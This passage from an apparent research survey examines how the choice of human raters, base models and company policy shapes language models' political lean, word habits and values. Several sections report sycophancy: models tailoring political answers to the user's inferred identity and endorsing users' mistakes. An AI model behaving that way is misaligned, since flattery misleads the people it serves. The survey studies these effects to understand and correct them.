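In this study, OpenAI's tuned model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did, including very liberal people, although people often cite the study as evidence that human feedback made models liberal. The tuned model's score fell by 0.111 for very conservative people and by 0.057 for very liberal people, so it moved about twice as far from the very conservative group as from the very liberal one.

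The general fall occurred because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while real groups are divided. If 60% of a group approves of a policy and 40% doesn't, a model that always approves scores only 0.6. Reward training can turn a modest majority among any group of annotators into near-certainty in the model.

The difference between OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and davinci seems to have arisen during training on human feedback. But OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so some of the difference may have come before any human feedback. AI21's tuned model moved in the same direction by about half as much, and Santurkar and colleagues describe it as similar to the base models.

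The evidence that models resemble their evaluators is only suggestive. The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models came closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans, and the InstructGPT annotators were mostly young people with degrees. Almost none were 65 or older, and the tuned models matched that age group poorly. The base models did too, so the annotators can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had asked the annotators the Pew questions. Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating the results as a description of OpenAI's workforce, since the company has not published who trained its commercial models.

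### Political lean since 2023

Most later measurements also place language models left of centre. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) lists several. Rozado gave 24 models political tests in 2024, and most scored left of centre. Yang and colleagues found that 76% of 43 models favoured the Democrats in that year's presidential race. In 2025 the company Promptfoo tested leading models on 2,500 political statements and placed all of them on the left, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

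Researchers disagree about when this lean appears. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites work by Faulborn and colleagues, who found that base models were often fairly neutral and tuned models leaned further left. It also cites Ceron and colleagues, who found political leanings already present in the pretraining text. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of two open model families. Tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the lean on some, including one about stay-at-home parenting. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and describes the post-training as a shallow change that left partisan structure intact.

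Part of the disagreement arises because base models are hard to poll. Some don't answer "yes" or "no" to a plain question, so researchers have to find another way to get an answer, and the result may depend on the method they use. A base model may look neutral because it has no consistent way of answering.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) raises the more basic problem that a model may tailor its answers to whoever it infers is asking. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently. With no information about who was asking, all six leaned left. On the 293 Pew questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, their answers were closer to the Democrats' 75–82% of the time.

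The researchers then added one sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. On 500 partisan questions, the share of responses closer to Democrats' answers fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. The researchers also asked the models who was probably asking such questions, and 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked what that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

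Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political tests partly measure how a model adapts to an imagined questioner. They also note that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right when answering a Republican. This is weak support for their conclusion, because there were only six models and a model that starts further left has more room to move right. But the shift itself is large. If a model gives Republicans Republican answers, comparing its default opinions with those of its annotators reveals little about what most users will see. Annotators may have taught it to agree with people more than they taught it political views.

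### Agreement with the user

Human feedback seems to reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of AI answers and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored such an answer higher.

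Sycophancy also increases during post-training, though the increase may begin before models are trained on preference comparisons. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often misleading cues, such as a suggested answer, made a model miss questions it could otherwise answer correctly. In OLMo-2, an open model, the rate was 5.3% before post-training and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained to imitate example answers. The researchers acknowledge that tuned models may make more use of everything in a prompt, not just misleading cues.

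A model's tendency to agree with users is much weaker evidence about selection, because people in general like to hear their opinions confirmed, not just those who sign up with Outlier or Mercor. Expertise may even help with factual mistakes. A doctor can see that a parent is wrong to ask for antibiotics and mark down an answer that goes along with the request. But medical expertise doesn't stop the doctor from favoring answers that confirm their own opinions on questions of value.

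### How the choice of raters changes the winner

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built PRISM, the dataset behind several results in earlier sections, to show how much it matters who gives feedback (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific. One group of 300 matched the British census on age, sex and ethnicity, and another group of 300 matched the American census. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not crowd out the others, and they balanced men and women where they could.

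The participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated. They were crowdworkers who earned £9 an hour and needed no professional qualification.

Each participant held up to six conversations, some about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models, drawn from 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The team gave participants no guidelines on what a good answer was, but instructed the models to stay under 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less.

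Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each one beat the others in the same conversation. The order depended on the raters. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than in the full sample. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. These shifts are uncertain because the regional groups were much smaller than the full sample, and even random samples of 100 people left the order of the top ten unclear. The order also depended on the subject. Claude 2 did well in conversations open to any topic and badly in controversial ones, while Zephyr, a small open model, showed the opposite pattern.

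To test the effect of changing who chooses, the team also let small groups of British or American participants pick one model for everybody, then looked at how the rest of the population had rated it. Groups of ten chose badly more often than groups of 100. When only American men chose, the American population as a whole tended to get a model it liked less. A group of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the whole population than a representative group of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white, which an average across the population would not have shown.

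No choice could have pleased everyone. Even the model most popular among Americans was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three others.

These experiments changed who chose between finished models, without training any. The result is relevant to companies because they make such choices when deciding which version to release. It doesn't show that training on the same people's labels would have produced different models.

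### A model trained on PRISM ratings

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned. One version learned from all participants' PRISM ratings together, and the other also adjusted itself to each participant. In September 2025, 530 of the original participants returned and talked with four models without knowing which was which: the two trained versions, the unchanged model, and one that received a description of the user.

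Participants preferred the models trained on PRISM, rating the pooled version 4.3 points and the personalised version 5.8 points above the unchanged model on a 100-point scale. An AI grader scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The PRISM-trained models scored higher than those without PRISM training by 0.50 points for flattery and excessive agreement, 0.63 for acting like a friend, and 0.46 for specific content. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unchanged model. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each of these traits, though specific content mattered most.

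A few tens of thousands of ratings made the model more flattering, even though Meta had already tuned it. The timing of this change is clear because the team controlled the extra training.

The version personalised to one rater's preferences beat the version based on the pool's by only about 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they reanalysed PRISM to predict which answer people would choose. Personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of shared preferences. Most of what PRISM raters taught therefore seems to be common to them.

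Both results concern individuals who each supplied only about six conversations, which gives a model little to learn from. A model can more easily pick up a slight lean across thousands of labels from one kind of person, but neither study tested for this.

### Experts, crowdworkers and an AI judge

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to judge which of two answers showed more of a trait, such as confidence, and checked how often people had preferred that answer. In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous models, people favoured answers that were well formatted, long, factually correct and confident, and were less likely to choose short or evasive ones.

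Another collection, MultiPref, has 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows how strongly their choices were associated with a trait, on a scale from −1 to 1. If one answer in every pair were clearly longer, a figure of 0.30 for length would mean that the judges chose the longer answer 65% of the time.

| Trait of the answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
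|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |

The experts rewarded the same things as everyone else, but a little less strongly. If these differences carry over to a trained model, replacing crowdworkers with experts should make its answers somewhat shorter and plainer, while replacing people with an AI judge should do the opposite.

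Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb. Alternatively, the experts' choices may have been noisier. The experts' average figures are 6% to 16% lower than the non-experts' on every trait in the table, and random errors would weaken every relationship at once. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to check whether the experts' choices followed something else more closely, such as accuracy in their own field.

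These differences seem small compared with those a developer can create deliberately. In 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to Chatbot Arena. It was more verbose than the public version in nearly every comparison (0.97 on the same scale) and more enthusiastic almost as consistently (0.95).

### "Delve"

The most popular example of a trace is the word "delves." *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) found that it appeared in biomedical abstracts in 2024 more than 20 times as often as expected from earlier years. Researchers had evidently been using chatbots, which overused the word.

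In 2024, Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that AI models' frequent use of "delve" came from annotators. The word is more common in formal Nigerian English than in British or American English, and AI companies have outsourced work to Africa. If the people who wrote and judged answers used the word at work, the models might have copied them.

Juzek and Ward (2025) tested part of this idea in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They compared a base version of Llama with its tuned version to find words that became more common in post-training. They then imitated the feedback process by asking people to choose between versions of a text, and participants tended to prefer the versions with such words. Human preferences can therefore produce this kind of overuse, which appears during post-training, when models learn from human feedback.

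There is less evidence that the models learned "delve" from Nigerian annotators. When OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT annotators, the most common nationalities among the 19 who replied were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Later models may have had other annotators, but no one outside the companies has been able to compare their writing with the models'. People may also prefer text with "delve" because it sounds educated, even if they wouldn't write it themselves. An experimenter could test this by having writers in Lagos and London judge the same texts, training a model on each group's choices, and counting how often each model uses the word.

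Some of a model's verbal habits don't come from annotators. Findeis and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models began to bring up goblins far too often, and that the company traced this in 2026 to a flaw in how it had trained their personality.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

Although a reward model is supposed to represent the people who judged the answers, a political lean in its scores may not come from them. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) found that open reward models trained on human preferences tended to score left-leaning statements higher. So did reward models that the team trained on datasets of true and false statements rather than on anyone's political preferences. The lean was strong on subjects such as climate and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

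A company that hired experts only to check facts might therefore shift its model's politics without asking anyone a political question. The datasets may correct more false claims from the right than from the left, or the reward models may have learned links between facts and politics from the text they were first trained on, but Fulay and colleagues did not settle which explanation is right.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that pretraining text influences the values of reward models, which developers usually build by further training a language model. The team examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, and scored every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work by some of the same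 researchers, a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

More generally, Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any human feedback, so it isn't evidence of the evaluators' influence.

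Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. With Qwen, a third base model, the gap remained even after 100,000. Expert judgments are expensive, and MultiPref covers only 10,000 pairs, with two expert labels for each. A reward model trained on a dataset that size could predict the experts' choices well and still carry many preferences that none of them expressed.

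Experts' labels may still have a substantial effect on the subjects they address. Few people who compare chatbot answers are choosing between love and freedom, so the data contained little about the values the team measured. A thousand comparisons about when to send a child to a clinic might quickly shift a model's judgment on that question.

The base model also affects the last step of training directly, because ideal training multiplies the odds that the model starts with:

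final odds = starting odds × exp(score gap / β)

With the earlier 60–40 split among paediatricians (a gap of 0.41) and a β of 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to give either reply ends up giving the more cautious one 98% of the time. A model that starts out nine times as likely to give the relaxed reply ends up giving the cautious one 87% of the time. If β is 0.5, which holds that second model closer to its starting point, it gives the cautious reply 20% of the time. Depending on the starting model and β, the same doctors could appear to have produced either a cautious chatbot or a relaxed one.

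### Company policy and other models' answers

Within post-training, the example answers may shape a model's values more than the comparisons do. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen base models on two public sets of example answers, WildChat and Alpaca, and tracked the models' positions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. On immigration, training on WildChat raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, while training on Alpaca raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Much of the change with WildChat came in the first tenth of training.

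Preference comparisons then changed these positions less. No stance on immigration moved by more than 18 points, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually expressed almost the same values, so choosing between them taught the model little about values. When the team built pairs whose values clearly differed, the comparisons did change the model's positions.

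Which experts a company hires to write answers may therefore matter more than which experts it hires to compare them. If both replies to the parent recommend a clinic visit and differ only in layout, it hardly matters whether the doctor choosing between them is cautious.

The experiment changed the model by swapping its data, without involving any annotators. WildChat's answers came from ChatGPT and Alpaca's from another OpenAI model. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat teaches neutrality because the version of ChatGPT behind it tended to give neutral or evasive answers. Values that OpenAI's staff and annotators put into those models could have passed to new models that neither group worked on. A trait that seems to come from current experts may therefore come from an older model's annotators.

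Company policy is another strong candidate to explain models' political traits. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove such bias from its own. In Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, Llama 4 Maverick was the closest of the six models to the centre on the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, with a score of −0.42 on a scale from −2 to 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash and China's DeepSeek-R1 were the furthest left at −1.23. Llama's score is consistent with Meta's policy having worked, but one model near the centre doesn't prove that it did.

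All six models leaned left, and they came from five companies in two countries, which makes the lean harder to explain by any one company's annotators or rules. Shared causes seem more likely, such as similar web text or training on one another's outputs. Annotators could also be a shared cause if every company recruits people with similar views, and the published data can't rule that out.

Written constitutions make the evaluators' influence even harder to spot. If a model ranks the answers itself by applying written principles, the finished model may depend heavily on the wording of a single sentence in them and not at all on who the contractors are. But written principles don't settle every case. Chalkidis found that all six developer projects in his survey aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and that developers rarely specified which should take priority when they conflict.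 Whoever judges those cases, whether a doctor or an AI grader, has to choose, and a trace of the evaluators' values is most likely to appear in those choices.

### Effects of who applies and who stays

None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of experts' self-selection or retention on a finished model. MultiPref compares experts with non-experts, but all of them had agreed to do the work. PRISM varies which crowdworkers do the choosing, and Christian and colleagues change the base model but keep the same labels. The political studies have no information about individual annotators.

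Existing data from PRISM could offer a first look at the effect of retention, since 530 of its 1,500 participants came back two years later. A researcher could train one model on the original ratings of those who returned and another on an equal number of ratings from those who didn't, then compare the two. However, the returners may differ from the others only in having kept their Prolific accounts, and they are not doctors or lawyers.

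A data company could run a better version with its own experts. It would give every new doctor the same 200 pairs in the first week, before reviewers' comments had taught them what the company likes. A year later, it would train one reward model on the first-week labels of the doctors who had stayed and another on the labels of those who had left. Any consistent difference in how the two models scored caution or bluntness would come from who stayed, because the doctors had not had time to adapt when they labeled the pairs.

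Self-selection is harder to study, because people who refuse the work produce no labels. A company could partly measure its effect by offering randomly chosen doctors different rates for the same short task. If those who accept only at $400 an hour judge the answers differently from those who accept at $100, the company's usual rate is shaping its data.

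## Should the pool be representative, and can it be made so?

If a company finds that cardiologists who work for $100 an hour judge chatbot answers differently from those who insist on $400, it still has to decide whose judgments it wants. Coyne argues that the choice depends on whether the company is asking annotators to extend the designers' judgment, give evidence, or exercise authority on the public's behalf.

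In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a chatbot that her father has advanced heart failure, types in his test results and asks how he is likely to do. About half of patients with results like his die within a year. The model could give her that figure at once. It could say that the illness is serious and ask how much she wants to know. Or it could describe the treatments and leave the figure out.

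### Three roles for an annotator

Annotators who extend the designers' judgment apply it to cases the designers have no time to decide. If the company wants its model to give figures when asked, these annotators should choose the reply with the figure, whatever they think of the policy. The company should hire people who are good at reproducing its decisions. Gold items and agreement between annotators are then fair tests, because someone who disagrees has probably misread the policy. OpenAI's recruitment for InstructGPT mostly fits this role.

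Annotators who give evidence know something the designers don't. The company needs cardiologists for the one-year survival figure. Their agreement is a useful sign because the question has a right answer. If five cardiologists each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right roughly 84% of the time. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistake, which is more likely if the company selected them for thinking alike.

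Annotators can also give evidence about what other people want. To learn what families want to hear, the company needs a representative sample of families, or people who are unusually good at judging their wishes. Agreement among annotators is then the wrong test, because differences among families are part of what the company is trying to measure. If 60% of families want the figure at once and 40% don't, the company should record that split rather than drop the 40%.

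Annotators with authority settle a question because of who they are. Coyne argues that a group can have this role only if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the company consents to its authority. A single annotator lacks this authority, but a group can act as a kind of "mini-legislature". Members of a parliament aren't expelled for voting with the minority, so annotators in this role shouldn't be judged by whether they agree with the majority either.

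| Role | Whom to select | Is agreement a fair test? | What to do with a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who reproduce the company's decisions | Yes | Treat it as error and apply the policy |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant expertise | Yes, if their errors are independent | Take the majority as the best guess |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample | No | Record the split |
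| Authority | A random or representative group | No | Apply a fair voting rule |

Some of these roles can't be combined. A company can't say that the public decided how its model gives bad news if it dismissed the evaluators who disagreed with its staff. A pool can more easily provide both evidence and authority. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the court chose the jurors at random.

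Instructions should also tell annotators what their role is, such as applying the company's rules ("Which best fits company policy?") or giving their own judgment ("Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?"). OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't say by whose standard. Coyne suspects that instructions like this partly explain why annotators often agree so little, since some may be answering for the company and others for themselves.

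### What cardiologists know

A panel of cardiologists need not mirror the public on drug doses, because a panel that matched the census but knew less pharmacology would give worse answers. But reasonable people persistently disagree about how to weigh candour against comfort, and no independent standard settles who is right. Coyne considers the extension and authority roles suitable for such questions, but not the evidence role, so expertise gives cardiologists no special standing on them. Cardiologists do have relevant experience, since they have watched many families hear bad news and may know how often people later wish they had heard it sooner. A company should collect that evidence, but it doesn't determine how much a few weeks of hope are worth compared with a few weeks to prepare.

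Even the choice of a drug dose can involve a value judgment. Suppose that, among 1,000 heart patients in a year, the higher of two doses of a blood thinner prevents 10 more strokes but causes 15 more serious bleeds. The higher dose is better only if a stroke is more than one and a half times as bad as a bleed. Cardiologists can estimate the number of strokes and bleeds, but patients may disagree about how bad one is relative to the other. If a guideline has already settled on a ratio, cardiologists will agree closely about which dose is correct, and a high kappa will hide the value judgment. A company could still separate the medical estimates from the value judgment by asking cardiologists only for the estimates and letting patients weigh strokes against bleeds.

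The question of the father's prognosis is harder to divide between cardiologists and families. His daughter's reaction to a blunt figure may affect whether he continues treatment, so the reply can change the outcome it describes. There is also no neutral answer to whether a man with even odds of surviving the year is "dying". A doctor may use the word to prompt a decision about hospice care, and its accuracy depends partly on the purpose it is used for. In a case like this, a company would do better to have both groups judge the same replies and give their reasons than to send each group half of the question.

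### A trial of the division of labour

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tried to let the public decide questions of value and experts decide questions of fact. About 300 Americans discussed how a chatbot should handle mental health questions, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements that had support across different groups. Seven mental health experts reworked the objectives in two hours of workshops. About 300 more members of the public then voted on the revised objectives. Between 96% and 98% of participants supported the final lists, as did at least 92% of every group the researchers examined, including groups defined by religion and political party.

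The experts then turned the objectives into 9 to 27 rules for each of three kinds of conversation. GPT-4o graded 65 AI answers by these rules, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' ratings of how well the answers met the objectives. The team proposed using such scores in training but did not train a model on them.

The results are encouraging about the factual half of the task, but less so about the value half. The experts reworded the public's objectives before the vote, so voters could reject a change but couldn't easily restore something the experts had cut. The vote was also nearly unanimous partly because the process kept only objectives with wide support. "Be honest" and "avoid causing despair" could both win 96% of the vote and still conflict when the daughter asks her question. The people who write the rules, in this case the experts, then have to make the trade-off.

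Coyne also favours separating the dimensions of a judgment, but admits that this leaves open how to weigh them against each other. Someone has to decide, and the same three roles are available for that decision.

### Arguments for and against a selected pool

Some selection is necessary. Few people could tell whether the one-year figure fits the father's test results, and averaging their guesses wouldn't help much. But this justifies selection only for questions that competence helps to answer. If a company selects cardiologists by testing them on survival rates, then has them choose between blunt and gentle replies, it has no reason to think the test improved those choices.

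Selection can also make a model more consistent. If half the training data rewards stating the figure and half rewards withholding it, the model may answer one daughter bluntly and the next evasively. But a company could get the same consistency without a like-minded pool by surveying a varied group, settling on a policy and hiring people to apply it. The policy could be to ask each user how much they want to know, which would leave less for any pool to decide.

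Companies can make a better argument from accountability. Coyne points out that when annotators merely extend the designers' judgment, the developer keeps full responsibility for what its model does. Developers also have an interest in how their products respond, much as a newspaper has an interest in its house style. On this view, a company that chooses its annotators carefully and answers for the results acts more responsibly than one that blames a crowd of annotators.

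This argument works only if the company acknowledges that the judgments are its own. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises that independent experts or the public guided its model but keeps much of the control. If a company admits only cardiologists who share its taste for gentle replies, then announces that "leading cardiologists" approved the model's bedside manner, its claim is true but misleading. The company could largely answer this charge by publishing its admission test and the share of applicants who failed it.

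The other main objection is that selection narrows the values a model learns. One reply is that some narrowing is desirable. Sap and colleagues found that people who scored higher on racist beliefs saw less racism in remarks against Black people, and a pool that mirrored the public would include such people. A company may reasonably refuse to learn from their labels, but it should state this limit as a rule so that others can object to it. An undisclosed recruitment test that removes people with racist views may also remove people who merely prefer plain speaking.

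Those who want a representative pool also have to say whom it should represent. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in holding that norms are legitimate only if everyone they affect could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion. By that standard, a pool for the prognosis question would represent patients and their families more than the general public, but a sample matched to the census would contain few people with advanced heart failure.

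### Recruiting by quota

The simplest remedy is to recruit set numbers of people from different groups. This can matter because the group that supplies the ratings affects the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had American and German participants rate answers to questions about gender, then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. On average across the seven models, training on liberals' ratings led to scores about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on women's ratings led to scores about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than training on men's. Another AI model did the scoring, but its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

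A balanced pool doesn't guarantee a balanced model, though. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) trained models to reproduce the spread of people's answers. Training brought the models closer to every ethnic group, but more diverse data did not reliably improve the match for minorities. White participants remained the best-matched group even when the researchers balanced the sample. In *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), models trained on people's cultural values captured the most prominent views but lost diversity. For one Nigerian group, every model family matched people's answers less well after training, and the Qwen models' score fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

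With experts, a company also has to know which traits to set quotas for. It could recruit equal numbers of male and female psychiatrists and still end up with only one approach to treating suicidal patients. It can also fill quotas only from the people who apply. If cardiologists who dislike AI never sign up, the company will fill a quota for women with women who don't mind AI.

### Weighting by known traits

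A company that already has its labels can give some of them more weight. Pollsters do this when their sample contains too few young people. The weight for a group is:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* tested the idea on simulated annotators. Half of the population was more likely to find tweets offensive than the other half. One training set had six labels per tweet from the tolerant half and three from the sensitive half, which gives weights of 0.75 and 1.5. The researchers therefore duplicated each label from the sensitive half, so that both halves had six per tweet.

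Models trained on the adjusted labels roughly matched models trained on a representative pool at estimating what share of people would find a tweet offensive. The adjustment hardly changed their yes-or-no verdicts, because an unbalanced pool had done those little harm. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, weighting did not clearly help across all tweets but seemed to help with ambiguous ones.

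The simulation was favourable to weighting because the researchers knew which half each annotator belonged to. Suppose that half of all male cardiologists and half of all female cardiologists prefer to state the one-year figure at once, and that doctors with this preference are twice as likely to get through selection. Two-thirds of the men and two-thirds of the women in the pool will then prefer the blunt reply. Weighting can restore the right balance of men and women, but 67% of the weighted pool will still prefer that reply, instead of 50%. Under the selection formula, weighting removes the error only if, within each weighted group, getting through selection is unrelated to the judgment. A company that has recorded age and sex but not attitudes to candour can't check this.

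Weighting also makes estimates less precise. Suppose hospital doctors without private patients make up 40% of a profession but only five of a company's 100 annotators. Each of the five gets a weight of 8, and each of the others about 0.63. By the usual survey formula, the weighted pool is about as informative as a balanced pool of 28 people. Two-fifths of the result now depends on five doctors and any views peculiar to them.

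### Keeping individual labels

Neither remedy helps much if the company reduces everyone's labels to a majority vote. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) urge dataset builders to publish each annotator's choices, comparing this to courts that publish dissenting opinions alongside a binding ruling. The preference dataset HelpSteer2 first included only averages, but an update added each annotator's choices. With individual labels, others can check which annotators were outvoted and weight the labels differently later.

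*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts how every annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The person running it chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their verdicts and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

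Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times as many seats as they had in the dataset's implicit jury, and the new juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The system predicted how each juror would judge a comment with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same answer for everyone.

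A medical company could use jury learning to show how a jury of cardiologists would judge the blunt reply, and how the verdict would change if half the seats went to patients. But it could only seat people whose labels it already had. Coyne treats jury learning as an example of the authority role, but the moderator designs the jury rather than drawing it at random from the public. Someone who dislikes a verdict can keep changing the jury until the verdict changes. Jury learning doesn't make the choice of jurors legitimate, but it does make it visible, which is an improvement on a majority vote whose members nobody chose deliberately.

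### Reward models that represent disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that some people love and others hate. Suppose 60% of families would rate a reply that gives the figure immediately 9 out of 10 and the other 40% would rate it 2, for an average of 6.2. Suppose also that every family would give a 6 to the reply that first asks how much the daughter wants to know. Training on the average would then favour giving the figure immediately.

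A reward model that keeps separate scores for the two groups makes other rules possible. Xu and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF, a method that optimises for the group it serves worst. It would choose the reply that asks first, because that reply's lowest score is 6 and the other's is 2. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that standard training rewards models equally for decisive choices whether or not annotators agreed. A model trained this way may be as confident on a disputed question as on a settled one.

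A company that represents disagreement still has to decide what to do about it. Averaging favours the larger group if its preference is strong enough, and the MaxMin rule can let a small group block something most people want. The company also needs to identify the groups first, which is difficult with a few dozen specialists whose differences aren't recorded on any form.

### Principles chosen by the public

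A company can ask the public to choose the principles that an AI judge will apply, rather than to judge thousands of answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 1,002 Americans who matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 principles, which moderation reduced to 275, and cast 38,252 votes.

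The team used the pattern of votes to sort participants into two opinion groups. It then scored each principle by multiplying the share of supporters in one group by the share in the other:

score = share who agree in group 1 × share who agree in group 2

The cutoff was about 0.72. A principle that 90% of both groups support scores 0.81 and is included. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other want the model to state a poor prognosis plainly, the score is 0.67 and the principle is excluded, although most people in both groups support it. The rule keeps either group from outvoting the other, but it also leaves contested questions without a principle, so the AI judge has to settle them some other way.

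In one experiment, a model trained on principles drawn from the public showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

The team also screened participants, turning away people who had not heard of generative AI because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The researchers wrote 21 opening principles, decided which proposals were relevant, and chose the cutoff so that the list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control depends on factors such as who takes part at which stage and how their input affects the outcome. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the problem that principles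 most participants chose also govern the model when it talks to people who rejected them.

OpenAI has kept more of the decision for itself. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's written rules, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The company adopted some of the changes drawn from the disagreements, postponed others and rejected the rest after internal review. In Coyne's terms, this process provided evidence about participants' preferences but gave them no authority, because their views were not binding. The 80% figure may overstate how well the rules match people's views, since OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to read English biased the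 sample, and that it never asked them to approve the final proposals.

A later project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), collected both rankings and rubrics from a crowd for contested questions. Scores based on the rubrics predicted rankings that the researchers had held back, so experts aren't the only people who can write useful rubrics, at least on questions of value.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that experiments run by companies can't supply the legitimacy that comes from democratic authorisation. It suggests that public bodies interpret the principles and that rules require developers to train their models accordingly. Beltoft and colleagues, who use Denmark as their example, admit that the same problem then arises earlier, because somebody has to design the first process before anyone has authorised it.

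Their own proposal is useful even without a parliament. They would mark each principle in a constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. For a contested principle, the document would record the minority's wording beside the majority's and give both the same standing. "State a poor prognosis when asked" might appear beside "Ask first how much the person wants to know", along with who proposed each and why. A disagreement would qualify only if it survived informed discussion, concerned values rather than facts, and came from a recognisable group. The last condition would exclude a lone dissenter with a good argument. So far the team has tested the process only in a computer simulation. It withstood bad faith from half of all citizens, provided that three-quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith.

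### Community Alignment and the choice of answers

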